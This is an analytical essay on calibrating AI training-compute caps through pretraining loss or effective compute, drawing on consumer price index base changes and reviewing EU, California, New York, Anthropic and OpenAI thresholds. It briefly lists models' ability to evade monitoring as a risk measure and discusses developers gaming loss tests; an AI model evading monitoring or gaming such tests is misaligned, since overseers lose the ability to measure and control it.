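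Replacing a test set should be much cheaper than replacing a base recipe, because nobody has to train an obsolete model. An agency can score existing models on both test sets and find the loss on the new one that corresponds to the old limit. The match won't be perfect, because in Ivanov's data losses on broad mixes of text correlate strongly, but losses on individual datasets don't always do so. A test set with several kinds of text would therefore be safer than one made only of code.

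Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the irreducible loss, or floor, and this unknown is what made the conversion to compute so uncertain. A direct limit on loss works without that number, but negotiators would still struggle to judge how much more effective compute they were allowing when they changed the limit. If the floor is 0.3 and the exponent is 0.15, moving the limit from 0.72 to 0.70 allows about 1.4 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.6 and the exponent is 0.10, the same change allows about 6 times as much.

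A cap on loss is harder to enforce than a cap on FLOP. Inspectors can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they run, but they need the model itself to check its loss. The developer can easily tell when to stop, though, because it can test the model repeatedly during pretraining.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to a limit based on it alone, mainly because loss describes a model before reinforcement learning. This second stage of training covers tasks such as coding and science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the figures Kaplan uses. The scores come from AECI, a capability index on roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks.

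| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. Epoch AI reports that the best models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year on its index, so they would have needed more than three and a half years to gain 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so it has more effective compute than o3 when measured by loss and less when measured by capability score.

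A rough calculation indicates how much effective compute the loss figures miss. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. If every further drop of 0.028 brought another 10 points, a model without o3's reinforcement learning would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3's score. According to the first two rows of the conversion table, reaching that loss would take 2 to 5 times GPT-4o's effective compute, whereas o3's actual loss implies at most 1.05 times. Two models are very weak evidence for how loss converts to capability, but even if the estimate is far off, a loss limit would miss most of o3's improvement.

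Ivanov estimated this gap from a larger set of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the loss of its base model, adjusted for the tokeniser. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3-point annual rise for the best downloadable models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent).

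If this holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might well be smaller, because developers could improve both stages of training during the period Ivanov studied, and a limit on loss would give them a reason to move effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects to this shift separately, because reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous way to increase capabilities.

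Loss and capability measures also disagree about the acceleration that METR found. It appears in OpenAI's loss in early 2026, but not in the capability indices that METR and Epoch AI publish. Techkoll summarises an explanation suggested by three METR researchers in a research note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models may differ in how effectively they use a long output, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. Whatever the explanation, a regulator who recalibrated by loss would have cut the cap much faster in 2026 than before, while one who used a capability index would have had no reason to change pace.

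Kaplan would track several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That may give a better picture of risk, but someone must decide how to weigh the measures against each other, which isn't necessary with a single loss figure. A change in the weights could move the limit as much as a change of base.

### Gaming the test and storing up progress

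Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers can shift the loss by changing how they arrange the training or format the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be highly capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that trick, so a developer would have to try something subtler, such as adopting an unusual tokeniser, training the model to predict several tokens at once, or adding data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo. Some of these changes could have legitimate reasons, so even a competent auditor might not be able to say what counts as cheating.

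In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers could easily raise the loss while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

Gaming is a bigger problem for a direct limit on loss than for recalibration. Under such a limit, every developer near the threshold gains from making its model look worse. If regulators use loss only to adjust a cap in FLOP, they can run the tests themselves on a few representative recipes. Developers could still hide their best methods, but they couldn't exceed the cap by manipulating a test score.

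Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, meaning progress that accumulates while a limit prevents developers from using it. If the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of three each year, after two years a developer could reach the limit with a ninth of the original compute. If the limit ended and the developer returned to the original amount of compute, its effective compute would jump ninefold. Other developers could make a similar jump if the new methods leaked or were stolen. A FLOP cap that regulators keep lowering has the same problem, because it also holds the loss at the same level.

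Even with these weaknesses, Larsen and colleagues think a loss limit would be better than no limit, though worse than some other ways of slowing AI. They think reinforcement learning and other later training could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

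Larsen and colleagues would favour the limit much more if it also restricted progress in pretraining methods, and they have published a separate plan for implementing such a restriction. If the restriction worked completely, pretraining recipes would stop improving and their multipliers would stay at 1, so a cap in FLOP would need no recalibration and the choice of base would hardly matter. Complete success seems unlikely, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect whether a researcher has thought of a better optimiser, so regulators would still need to test the best known recipe against the agreed loss periodically.

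## How statistical agencies choose and change a base period

A limit on loss needs no base recipe, but governments may prefer a cap in FLOP because inspectors can check it more easily. If they use effective compute to revise that cap, they will eventually have to replace the base while the cap is in force. Statistical agencies have the same problem with consumer price indices (CPIs), which track the cost of what households buy. Pensions, wage contracts and interest rates can depend on these indices, so changing the base can affect many people. Japan's latest change, in August 2026, barely moved measured inflation, but when Nigeria changed its base in 2025, the headline rate fell by ten percentage points in a month.

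### Three periods called the base year

The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a chapter of the international manual for agencies that compile these indices, distinguishes three reference periods:

- The **weight reference period** is when households did the spending that determines how much each product counts.
- The **price reference period** supplies the prices with which the agency compares current ones.
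- The **index reference period** is when the index equals 100.

"Base year" can mean the period that supplies an index's weights, the period whose prices later prices are compared with, or the period in which the index equals 100, and these often differ. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Re-referencing and linking price indexes* describes a 2025 update of Australia's consumer price index that takes its weights from spending in the 2023–24 financial year but uses September 2025 for the other two periods. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* describes an index that equals 100 in 2002 but, by 2019, was a chain of nine baskets and used one from 2017.

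The word "rebasing" is also confusing because agencies use it differently. Statistics Canada uses it to mean changing the year in which the index equals 100. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, in *Highlights of Consumer Price Index (CPI) Rebasing* (2025), uses it to mean updating the weight and price periods, which is a much bigger change.

The same confusion can arise with effective compute. The reference year in Ho and colleagues' language-model trend is only an index reference period, but replacing an LSTM with a 2023 transformer as the reference architecture is more like changing the weights and prices.

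### Bread and computers

Suppose households buy only bread and computers. In 2020 they spend 80 percent of their money on bread and 20 percent on computers. By 2025 bread costs 25 percent more and computers cost 75 percent less. Households still split their spending 80 to 20, because they now buy many more computers. In 2026 the price of bread rises another 4 percent and the price of computers falls another 20 percent.

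| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 | Inflation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of bread | 100 | 125 | 130 | 4% |
| Price of computers | 100 | 25 | 20 | −20% |
| Index with 2020 quantities, 2020 = 100 | 100 | 105 | 108 | 2.9% |
| The same index, 2025 = 100 | 95.2 | 100 | 102.9 | 2.9% |
| Index with 2025 quantities, 2025 = 100 | – | 100 | 99.2 | −0.8% |

Re-referencing divides the whole series by 1.05, so inflation stays at 2.9 percent. Any difference comes from rounding, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics does not count as a revision.

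With the new weights, the same prices show deflation instead of inflation. The old index still uses the quantities from 2020, when people bought few computers. At 2025 prices, those computers make up less than 5 percent of the basket, so a further fall in their price barely lowers the index. The new index gives computers their actual share of 20 percent.

A Laspeyres index weights prices by the earlier period's quantities, and a Paasche index weights them by the later period's. People tend to buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so a Laspeyres index usually overstates the rise in the cost of living and a Paasche index usually understates it. In an Australian example with three kinds of socks, prices rise by 30.2 percent on the Laspeyres index and 26.9 percent on the Paasche. The Fisher index, which is the geometric average of the two indexes, gives 28.5 percent.

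### When the base cancels

Broda and Weinstein (2007), in *Defining Price Stability in Japan*, give an example with two brands of beer that both cost 300 yen. The price of one then doubles to 600 yen and the price of the other halves to 150. A basket with one bottle of each now costs 25 percent more. A geometric index is the square root of the product of the two price ratios, √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so it shows no inflation.

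The arithmetic average also depends on which year is the base. If the second year is the base, with equal spending on the two brands, the price ratios going back to the first year are 0.5 and 2, so their average is again 1.25. By this measure, beer was 25 percent more expensive in each year than in the other, which is impossible. The geometric average is 1 whichever year is the base.

With several goods and fixed spending shares w₁, w₂ and so on, the geometric index for year t is

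I(t) = (p₁(t)/p₁(0))^w₁ · (p₂(t)/p₂(0))^w₂ · …

The base-year prices p(0) contribute the same factor every year, so they cancel when the index for one year is divided by the index for another. In the bread and computer example, inflation in 2026 is 1.04^0.8 × 0.80^0.2 − 1, or −1.3 percent, whether the price base is 2020 or 2025. The spending shares don't cancel, so a new spending survey can still change measured inflation.

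Effective compute behaves like this only when all the recipes have the same exponent. Otherwise, regulators need a careful way to move from one base to the next.

### Choosing a period and linking across it

The IMF manual recommends new weights at least once every five years. If an agency updates its weights less often than once a year, the manual recommends a full year over a shorter price reference period. In a single month, some seasonal goods are unavailable or unusually expensive, and starting the index in an unusual month can make later changes look too large or too small. If an agency can't use a full year, six months is better than a quarter, and a quarter is better than a month.

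Spending can be unusual even over a whole year. Shimakita (2015), an official at Japan's statistics bureau, explains in *The new procedure for calculating seasonal items indices in Japanese chained CPI* that Japan took its weights from 2010, when many households were buying televisions before the switch to digital broadcasting in July 2011. As a result, televisions counted for too much in the index for years after most people had stopped buying them. The international manual advises agencies to choose weights that are unlikely to change much, but Shimakita notes that normal and abnormal spending are hard to tell apart in practice.

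The same advice would count against a base recipe that developers used only briefly. A transformer that follows the 2020 guidance on model size and data would be a poor choice, because better guidance appeared within two years.

When the new basket is ready, the agency runs it alongside the old one. In the manual's example, the agency surveys households in 2015, processes the results in 2016, and collects prices for both baskets throughout 2017. The new index replaces the old one in January 2018. Both indices cover 2017, so the agency can compare them and calculate a link factor.

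The simplest case links the old and new series at a single month. In December 2017 the manual's old index for food and soft drinks is 119.88 and the new one is 100. To continue the old series, users multiply each new value by 1.1988. To put the old series on the new base, they multiply each old value by 0.8341, the reciprocal of that factor. Every component has its own factor, such as 1.325 for bread and cereals and 1.119 for meat.

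The choice of overlap period can affect measured inflation. In another of the manual's examples, the same prices give inflation for January 2018 of 3.5 percent if the agency switches baskets at December 2017, and 3.2 percent if it uses the new basket for the whole of 2017.

Frequent linking can also distort an index. In the Australian sock example, prices and quantities change for two periods and then return to their starting values. A direct comparison correctly gives 100, but linking every period gives 101.6 with a Laspeyres index, 98.2 with a Paasche index and 99.9 with a Fisher index. The Australian Bureau of Statistics therefore advises against linking more than once a year.

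Exact conversions of effective compute don't drift in this way. If regulators convert from recipe A to B and then from B to C by matching losses, they get the same answer as converting directly from A to C. They would get drift if they instead multiplied efficiency gains measured at a fixed amount of compute. With the invented recipes from the derivation, multiplying N's gain over T by T's gain over O at 10^25 FLOP gives 1,265, but comparing N directly with O gives 1,789.

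Finally, the agency decides whether to reset the index to 100. According to the manual, most agencies do, partly because users who ignore announcements will notice a sudden change in the numbers, but keeping the old reference period is probably more helpful to the large majority of users, who only follow overall inflation.

### Contracts written on an old base

In December 1996 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it would re-reference its main index from 1982–84 = 100 to 1993–95 = 100, starting with the figure for January 1999. It also planned to stop publishing an older version based on 1967. *BLS to Maintain Current Reference Base of 1982-84=100* explains why the bureau dropped both plans. Re-referencing would have made the index numbers smaller, so rounding would have lost more precision, and users would have had to convert their figures for no real benefit. The smallest change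 that an index rounded to one decimal place can show is 0.05 percent when the index is at 200 and 0.1 percent when it is at 100.

The bureau warned users not to confuse this decision with its new weights, which were based on spending in the same years, 1993–95, and went ahead in February 1998. An American who heard about "the new 1993–95 base" could easily have confused the new weights, which affected measured inflation, with a change of base period, which does not affect it.

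In later guidance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains how to handle a contract that refers to a base the bureau no longer publishes. The user divides each month's index by the previous month's, sets a chosen month to 100, and multiplies forward by the ratios. If January 2015 equals 100, the index for December 2016 is 103.305. The bureau also compares the versions of its index based on 1967 and 1982–84 for each year from 2000 to 2005, and the annual inflation rates are identical to one decimal place.

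Australia re-referenced its index in October 2025, from 2011–12 = 100 to September 2025 = 100. It rarely does this because the change causes trouble for people with escalation contracts, in which payments rise with the index. To help them, the Australian Bureau of Statistics planned to publish a full list of conversion factors in its December 2025 release. For clothing and footwear nationally, multiplying a quarterly figure on the new base by 1.01541 gives the figure on the old base. If a contract raises a payment when that index passes 105 on the old base, the trigger on the new base is about 103.4, and the payment rises on the same day.

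This is the closest precedent for a rule written in effective compute. The rule can either keep its original number, as long as someone publishes a conversion, or switch to the new one, and its requirements stay the same either way.

### American growth at 1970 prices

Re-referencing is harmless, but old weights can distort an index badly when one product changes much faster than the rest. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US economic growth in 1998, valuing output at the prices of different years.

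| Year whose prices value the output | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Most of the difference comes from products whose relative prices fell, especially computers. Suppose an economy makes $95 billion of ordinary goods and $5 billion of computers at today's prices. Output of ordinary goods then grows by 2 percent and output of computers by 40 percent, so the whole economy grows by 3.9 percent. At old prices, when computers cost 20 times as much, the same initial output of computers counts as $100 billion instead of $5 billion, and the economy grows by 21.5 percent.

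Whelan thinks these figures understate the problem, because the calculation used broader product categories than the official one. With 1992 as the base, the calculation gives 5.5 percent growth for 1998, while the government's unpublished estimate was 6.6 percent.

Until 1996 the US government valued output at the prices of a single base year, which it moved forward every five years. In 1995 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, warned that this method overstated growth after the base year and understated it before. For one quarter, the fixed-price method showed growth while an alternative with updated prices showed a decline. Moving the base year forward made recent figures more accurate but older ones less accurate. It also caused predictable revisions, such as the two-point difference between the first two rows of the table.

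The government therefore switched to a chained Fisher index, which compares each period with the one before, using the prices of both. Measured growth no longer depends on the choice of base year, but the components of output no longer add up to the total. Whelan shows that subtracting the official figure for computers from total output is invalid and makes growth in the rest of the economy look too low, at only 2.1 percent a year from 1996 to 1998.

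An LSTM base exaggerates the growth of large training runs in a similar way. Whelan also asks why anyone should care what output would have been worth at some old year's prices, since nobody would have bought so many computers at those prices. One could ask the same about the effective compute of a large transformer in LSTM units, because no developer would train an LSTM with 10^27 FLOP.

The comparison supports using a recent base to describe progress, but it doesn't show that an old base always gives the wrong cap. In the derivation, a cap fixed by loss and converted with full scaling curves was the same for any base that could reach that loss. There is no equivalent for GDP, because economists have no separate measure of output, like loss, to check the different answers against.

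### Japan changes its base after a policy decision

In March 2001 the Bank of Japan began supplying banks with far more money than they were required to hold, a policy known as quantitative easing. The bank promised to continue until inflation, excluding fresh food, was sustainably at zero or higher. Fukui (2006), the bank's governor, explains in *New framework for the conduct of monetary policy* why the bank decided in March 2006 that it had met this condition. Inflation had been at or above zero for four consecutive months and had reached 0.5 percent in January. He also pointed to rising wages and a stronger economy.

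The bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in July. On 25 August the government moved the index from a 2000 base to a 2005 base and recalculated the year's figures. A SafeHaven table gives core inflation, which excludes fresh food, on both bases.

| 2006 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
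| New base | −0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Broda and Weinstein use this episode to criticise the bank's confidence in the index. The new figures put inflation close to zero. Broda and Weinstein overstate this when they describe the figures as consistently negative until the bank raised rates, since they also report a rate of 0.1 percent for March. Even so, the January figure, the latest available when the bank made its decision in March, would have been negative.

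Haver Analytics' *New CPI Shows Smaller Upturn in Japanese Inflation* (2006) gives two causes for the smaller upturn. Computer prices had fallen so far that their index stood at 16 on the old base, and the statisticians reset it to 100, which made further falls count more than six times as much. They also raised the weight of mobile phone charges, which had been falling sharply, from 74 to 208 parts in 10,000. The reset changed measured inflation because each product's index was reset separately before they were averaged again, as in the bread and computer example. Resetting only the overall index to 100 would not have changed inflation.

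According to Fukui (2006), in *The outlook for Japan's economy and the conduct of monetary policy*, the bank had expected the new base to lower inflation by slightly less than 0.3 percentage points, about as much as the previous change had. That would have left January's rate just above 0.2 percent. The actual fall averaged about 0.5 points. Fukui attributes the difference to changes in how statisticians calculated some existing items, such as mobile phone charges, and expected it to shrink after the first year.

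Business Recorder reported that the yen and bond yields immediately fell as a result and that investors became less confident of another rate rise. According to the NLI Research Institute, the government also delayed declaring an end to deflation.

The threshold stayed at zero when the index changed. To keep the condition exactly as strict, the bank would have needed a new threshold of about −0.5 percent. That would have been a strange choice for a central bank, which wants stable prices. If the new index measures prices better, the old threshold was probably too low. A training cap is different if the parties have already agreed on the loss they want to prevent. A new base then gives them no reason to make the limit stricter or looser, so they should always convert it to that base.

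Past changes also don't reliably predict the size of the next one. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Retroactive results in 2020-base, Consumer Price Index* (2021) compares the 2015 and 2020 bases for the first half of 2021. The new base lowered January's inflation rate by 0.1 percentage points and June's by 0.7, from 0.2 percent to −0.5 percent.

The latest change, on 28 August 2026, had a much smaller effect. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Retroactive results for 2025-base, Consumer Price Index* (2026) again gives inflation rates on both bases, for January to June. Overall inflation was the same on both in five of the six months, and the new base lowered the June rate from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of that difference came from rounding, since the unrounded rates were about 1.67 and 1.64 percent. Mobile phone charges, which had pulled inflation down in 2006, now pushed it up slightly.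 The bureau did not revise the rates for 2025.

Japan uses the index to adjust pensions, and Shimakita argues that revising old figures would confuse people about payments they had already received.

### Nigeria links two different baskets

In February 2025 Nigeria replaced the 2009 base period of its consumer price index. Adigun (2025), in *Nigeria's inflation rate drops to 24.48% in January 2025 amid CPI rebasing*, reported annual inflation of 34.80 percent for December 2024 on the old base and 24.48 percent for January 2025 on the new one. The difference between these two figures does not measure how much inflation slowed, because the base changed between them.

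Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics moved the reference year for weights to 2023 and for prices to 2024. At the same time, it adopted a new classification of products, changed its formulas, and expanded the basket from 740 to 934 varieties. The weight of food and soft drinks fell from 51.8 to 40.0 percent. Much of that decline came from moving restaurant meals to a different category, whose weight rose from 1.2 to 12.9 percent.

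The bureau labelled the new index 2024 = 100, but the tables set only December 2024 to 100. The index was 88.9 in January 2024 and 110.68 in January 2025, which gives the annual rate of 24.48 percent, apart from rounding. Taken literally, the same table shows prices rising 10.7 percent between December 2024 and January 2025.

A problem arose a year later, when December 2024 was about to become the starting point for annual inflation. The bureau's director of price statistics, quoted in Vanguard, expected a rate of 31.2 percent for December 2025 on the single-month base. The rate published for November was 14.45 percent, according to Trust Radio's *Inflation drops to 15.15% in December*. These figures imply an index level of about 114 for November 2024, so December 2024 was a low point between two much higher months.

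In January 2026 Nigeria's statistics bureau changed the base period of its consumer price index, setting the average of all twelve months of 2024 to 100. Nairametrics' *Nigeria inflation hits 15.15% by December 2025 after CPI methodology review* (2026) reports that the resulting inflation rate for December 2025 was 15.15 percent. The rate for November rose to 17.33 percent, and FocusEconomics' *Nigeria* reports that the bureau revised every month back to January.

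The bureau described this as a longer index reference period, but re-referencing can't change an inflation rate, so the bureau must also have changed how it linked the old and new series. Linking was hard because the bureau had, according to Vanguard, added more than 400 products and removed over 200. The case supports following the manual's advice to use a whole year and testing a link on several dates before relying on it.

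### Changing the base of a training cap

These cases suggest a procedure for replacing the base recipe of a training cap. Suppose a treaty caps effective compute at 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, measured against the old recipe O, and the parties want to switch to the newer recipe T.

They should announce the date of the switch well in advance, as US statisticians did with their plan for 1999. This gives developers and inspectors time to object, and an agency can still change its plan if it hears a good objection. Long notice would be dangerous if the switch tightened the cap, because developers could hurry to finish large runs first. If the switch doesn't change the real limit, they have nothing to gain by rushing.

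During the notice period, the agency should run both bases on the same performance test, using recipes from the same developers. Japan publishes six months of results on both bases. For a training cap, a range of compute budgets matters more than a range of months, so a good overlap would include runs of T up to the cap and runs of O as large as the agency can afford.

The agency should then publish the conversion and the data behind it. In this example, the number in the treaty would change from 3.2 × 10^27 to 10^25 on the day of the switch, but every developer could still train with as many actual FLOP as the day before.

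If the parties also want a stricter cap, they should adopt it on a different date from the new base. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to introduce its new weights and its new reference period a year apart, which would have let users see the effect of each. In Nigeria, it is hard to tell how much of the ten-point drop in inflation came from new weights, new formulas or prices actually rising more slowly. Developers would have the same difficulty if a new base, a new test and a lower cap took effect together.

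The agency also needs a rule for errors it finds later. Japan's practice of not revising official figures makes sense for pensions, because a small error costs each person little, but a wrong training cap could let a developer build a model that the parties agreed to prevent. It would be safer to keep the agreed loss as the legal standard and correct the conversion when better data arrive, after a short notice period so that nobody breaks the rule by accident.

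### Where the comparison fails

A statistical agency can look up what bread cost in 1970, but there is no record of the loss an LSTM would have reached with 10^25 FLOP, because nobody has trained one that large. Someone has to run the old recipe again or extrapolate its scaling curve. Price statisticians sometimes fill gaps in a similar way. In one of the IMF manual's examples, brisket is new to the basket and has no price history, so the agency assumes that its price moved like that of stewing beef. But brisket is less than half a percent of the food budget in that example, whereas the whole value of an effective-compute index could depend on an extrapolation across many orders of magnitude.

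Consumer price indices also get their weights from real spending. An agency surveys what households buy to decide how much bread should count relative to computers, and it can repeat the survey in five years. Regulators need no weights if they measure performance by loss alone. But if they combine loss with tests of coding, science and the ability to evade monitoring, as Kaplan's proposal might require, they have nothing like household spending to base the weights on. They would have to argue about the weights directly, and every developer would have an interest in the outcome.

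A single link factor, 1.1988, converts every later value in a given price series, but the right factor between O and T grows with the size of the run. A factor from small test runs could therefore make the cap far too loose. The agency should publish a conversion curve, or at least a separate factor for each threshold in the treaty, just as Australia publishes one for each product group and city.

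An error in the link also affects a cap for longer than it affects the inflation rate, which is what most people use a price index to measure. Annual inflation is wrong for about a year, until both ends of the comparison are on the new basket. A cap depends on the level of the index, so it stays wrong until someone corrects the error.

Five years between updates would probably be too long for training recipes. At an efficiency gain of 3× a year, the compute needed for a given loss falls 243-fold in that time, so the old base may no longer be practical to run at the scale needed for a good overlap. It would make more sense to switch while the agency can still afford to train both recipes to the loss that the cap is meant to prevent.

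## What AI rules and company policies say about the base

Statistical agencies publish their base periods and explain how they link old series to new ones, but AI rules have no equivalent yet. The main laws set thresholds in plain FLOP and provide for revising them, but give no base for calculating the new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used effective compute in their policies without publishing a full base.

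### The European threshold

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The threshold selects models for these duties, and developers may exceed it. According to a recital that Heim and Koessler quote, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

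Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason. This is close to recalibration, but the article doesn't specify a base, a performance measure or a date.

It is unclear even whether the threshold should rise or fall. The act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so Heim and Koessler think the threshold should follow the frontier, which means it would rise as the largest training runs grow. A regulator who wanted to keep catching models of the same capability would instead lower it as training became more efficient. If frontier runs grow 4.2-fold a year and efficiency improves 3-fold a year, then after three years the first approach gives a threshold of 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the second gives 3.7 × 10^23, a 2,000-fold difference.

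The article also mentions hardware efficiency, and Heim and Koessler suspect that its inclusion reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^25 FLOP, but they don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable.

By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The EU amended the act in July through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the stated purpose was to simplify how the act works in practice.

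### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. California counts fine-tuning and other later changes to a model toward the total. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, and the legislature then decides. The department must consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those criteria favour raw compute over effective compute. New York's lawmakers can amend their figure too, but neither law specifies an older training recipe or a rate of progress to guide a revision.

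As methods improve, developers may be able to train important models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The European threshold of 10^25 operations has the opposite problem, because it covers more and more models.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Under its first policy (Anthropic, 2023), the company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. Later versions changed this rule considerably.

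| Version | When to assess a model | Comparison | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | After a 4× rise in effective compute, and every three months | Not specified | Capabilities, for example loss on a test set |
| 2024–2025 | After a 4× rise, or six months of better fine-tuning and similar methods | The last fully assessed model | A weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science (planned) |
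| 2026 | Risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any "significantly more capable" model | Models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly | Not specified |

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. It didn't say from what date to count those improvements, so the base was undefined. Anthropic also aimed for a 6× safety buffer, so that its tests should give a warning well before a model became dangerous. If Anthropic had measured the testing interval and the buffer against the invented old recipe O, they would equal 3.0× and 4.2× against the newer recipe T. The buffer would still be larger than the testing interval, but with less room for error.

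The buffer was hard to measure on any base. On a page that tracks changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not explicitly design its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It relied on rough predictions instead, and the next version of the policy dropped the requirement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) comes closer to naming a base. It defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equivalent to multiplying the training compute of "the baseline model" by K. The baseline is presumably the last fully assessed model, so Anthropic would replace its base after each full assessment. This works well for a testing schedule because several small upgrades eventually add up to enough to trigger a new assessment. Each full assessment also checks for dangerous capabilities directly, so errors in the index don't build up. A cap that relied only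 on comparisons between neighbouring generations would lack this direct check.

Anthropic still treated the choice of performance measure as an open research question, and the policy gives no weights for the planned datasets. The weights could determine whether a model needs testing. If a new model shows a 5× gain on coding and 3× on science, a geometric average with equal weights gives 3.9×, just below the trigger, but giving coding a weight of 60 percent raises the result to 4.1×, above it. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the same definition.

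One rule in Anthropic's 2024 policy resembles a cap. If a model needed stronger protection against theft than the company could yet provide, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability until it had that protection. The policy defined "comparable or greater" as at least 1× the first model's effective compute. The choice of base doesn't affect a 1× threshold, because the result depends only on whether the new model at least matches the first one on the test, so only the test needs a precise definition.

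The same policy set a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress at roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year. To get this figure, Anthropic multiplied three estimated annual rates for 2018 to 2024: 4.2× from larger training runs, 2.8× from better algorithms and an informal 3× from improvements after training. The product is about 35× a year, or roughly 1,000× over two years. The 2.8× comes from the language-model trend of Ho and colleagues. Replacing it with 1.13×, Whitfill's rough correction of that trend, would lower the threshold to about 200×.

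By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had replaced this figure with a doubling of the rate of progress. A footnote gives the example of a normal 9× increase becoming 81×. This version depends much less on the base because, with power-law curves, a doubled rate is doubled on every base, whereas a fixed figure such as 1,000× represents a different amount of progress on each. For example, if the footnote's figures use T as the base, the same progress against O is 15.6× and 243×, and 243 is still the square of 15.6.

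### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Sonnet

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the model was more capable than its earlier Opus model but did not reach the 4× trigger. Anthropic had not published a base or a detailed method, and outside commenters disagreed about what the statement meant.

Some thought that effective compute depends only on performance, so models that perform equally well have the same effective compute. Others thought it meant actual compute times an efficiency multiplier, which researchers would measure by comparing architectures under the best split between model size and data.

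The two readings differ for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of data to make it cheaper to run. Suppose an older model used 10^25 FLOP with the best split. A new model uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the same recipe, but with a quarter of the ideal number of parameters and four times the ideal amount of data. By Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, it performs only as well as a model with the best split and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its effective compute has therefore risen 2.8× on the first reading and 5× on the second, and only the 5× increase would trigger new tests.

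Anthropic's 2023 definition fits the first reading better because it relies on measures such as loss. But even that reading requires knowing the base's split. If the older model had the same lopsided split as the new one, the increase between them would be 5× on either reading.

Anthropic assessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dangerous capabilities anyway, so the dispute probably had little practical effect. The same uncertainty returned in 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* restates the trigger of 4× or six months, and Anthropic concluded that the model met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4. *Opus 4.1 is an incremental improvement* points out that this made the formal testing process optional. Outsiders couldn't check the conclusion without knowing the base and the measured multiplier.

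The six-month rule was an important backup. A trigger based on pretraining loss alone would have missed the improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet regardless of the base, because the two models had nearly the same loss, according to Kaplan's figures.

### OpenAI's twofold trigger

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, but it didn't name a base either. A twofold trigger needs more precise measurement than a fourfold one. On the invented base curve from the first section, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 0.04, so an error of 0.01 is a quarter of that drop.

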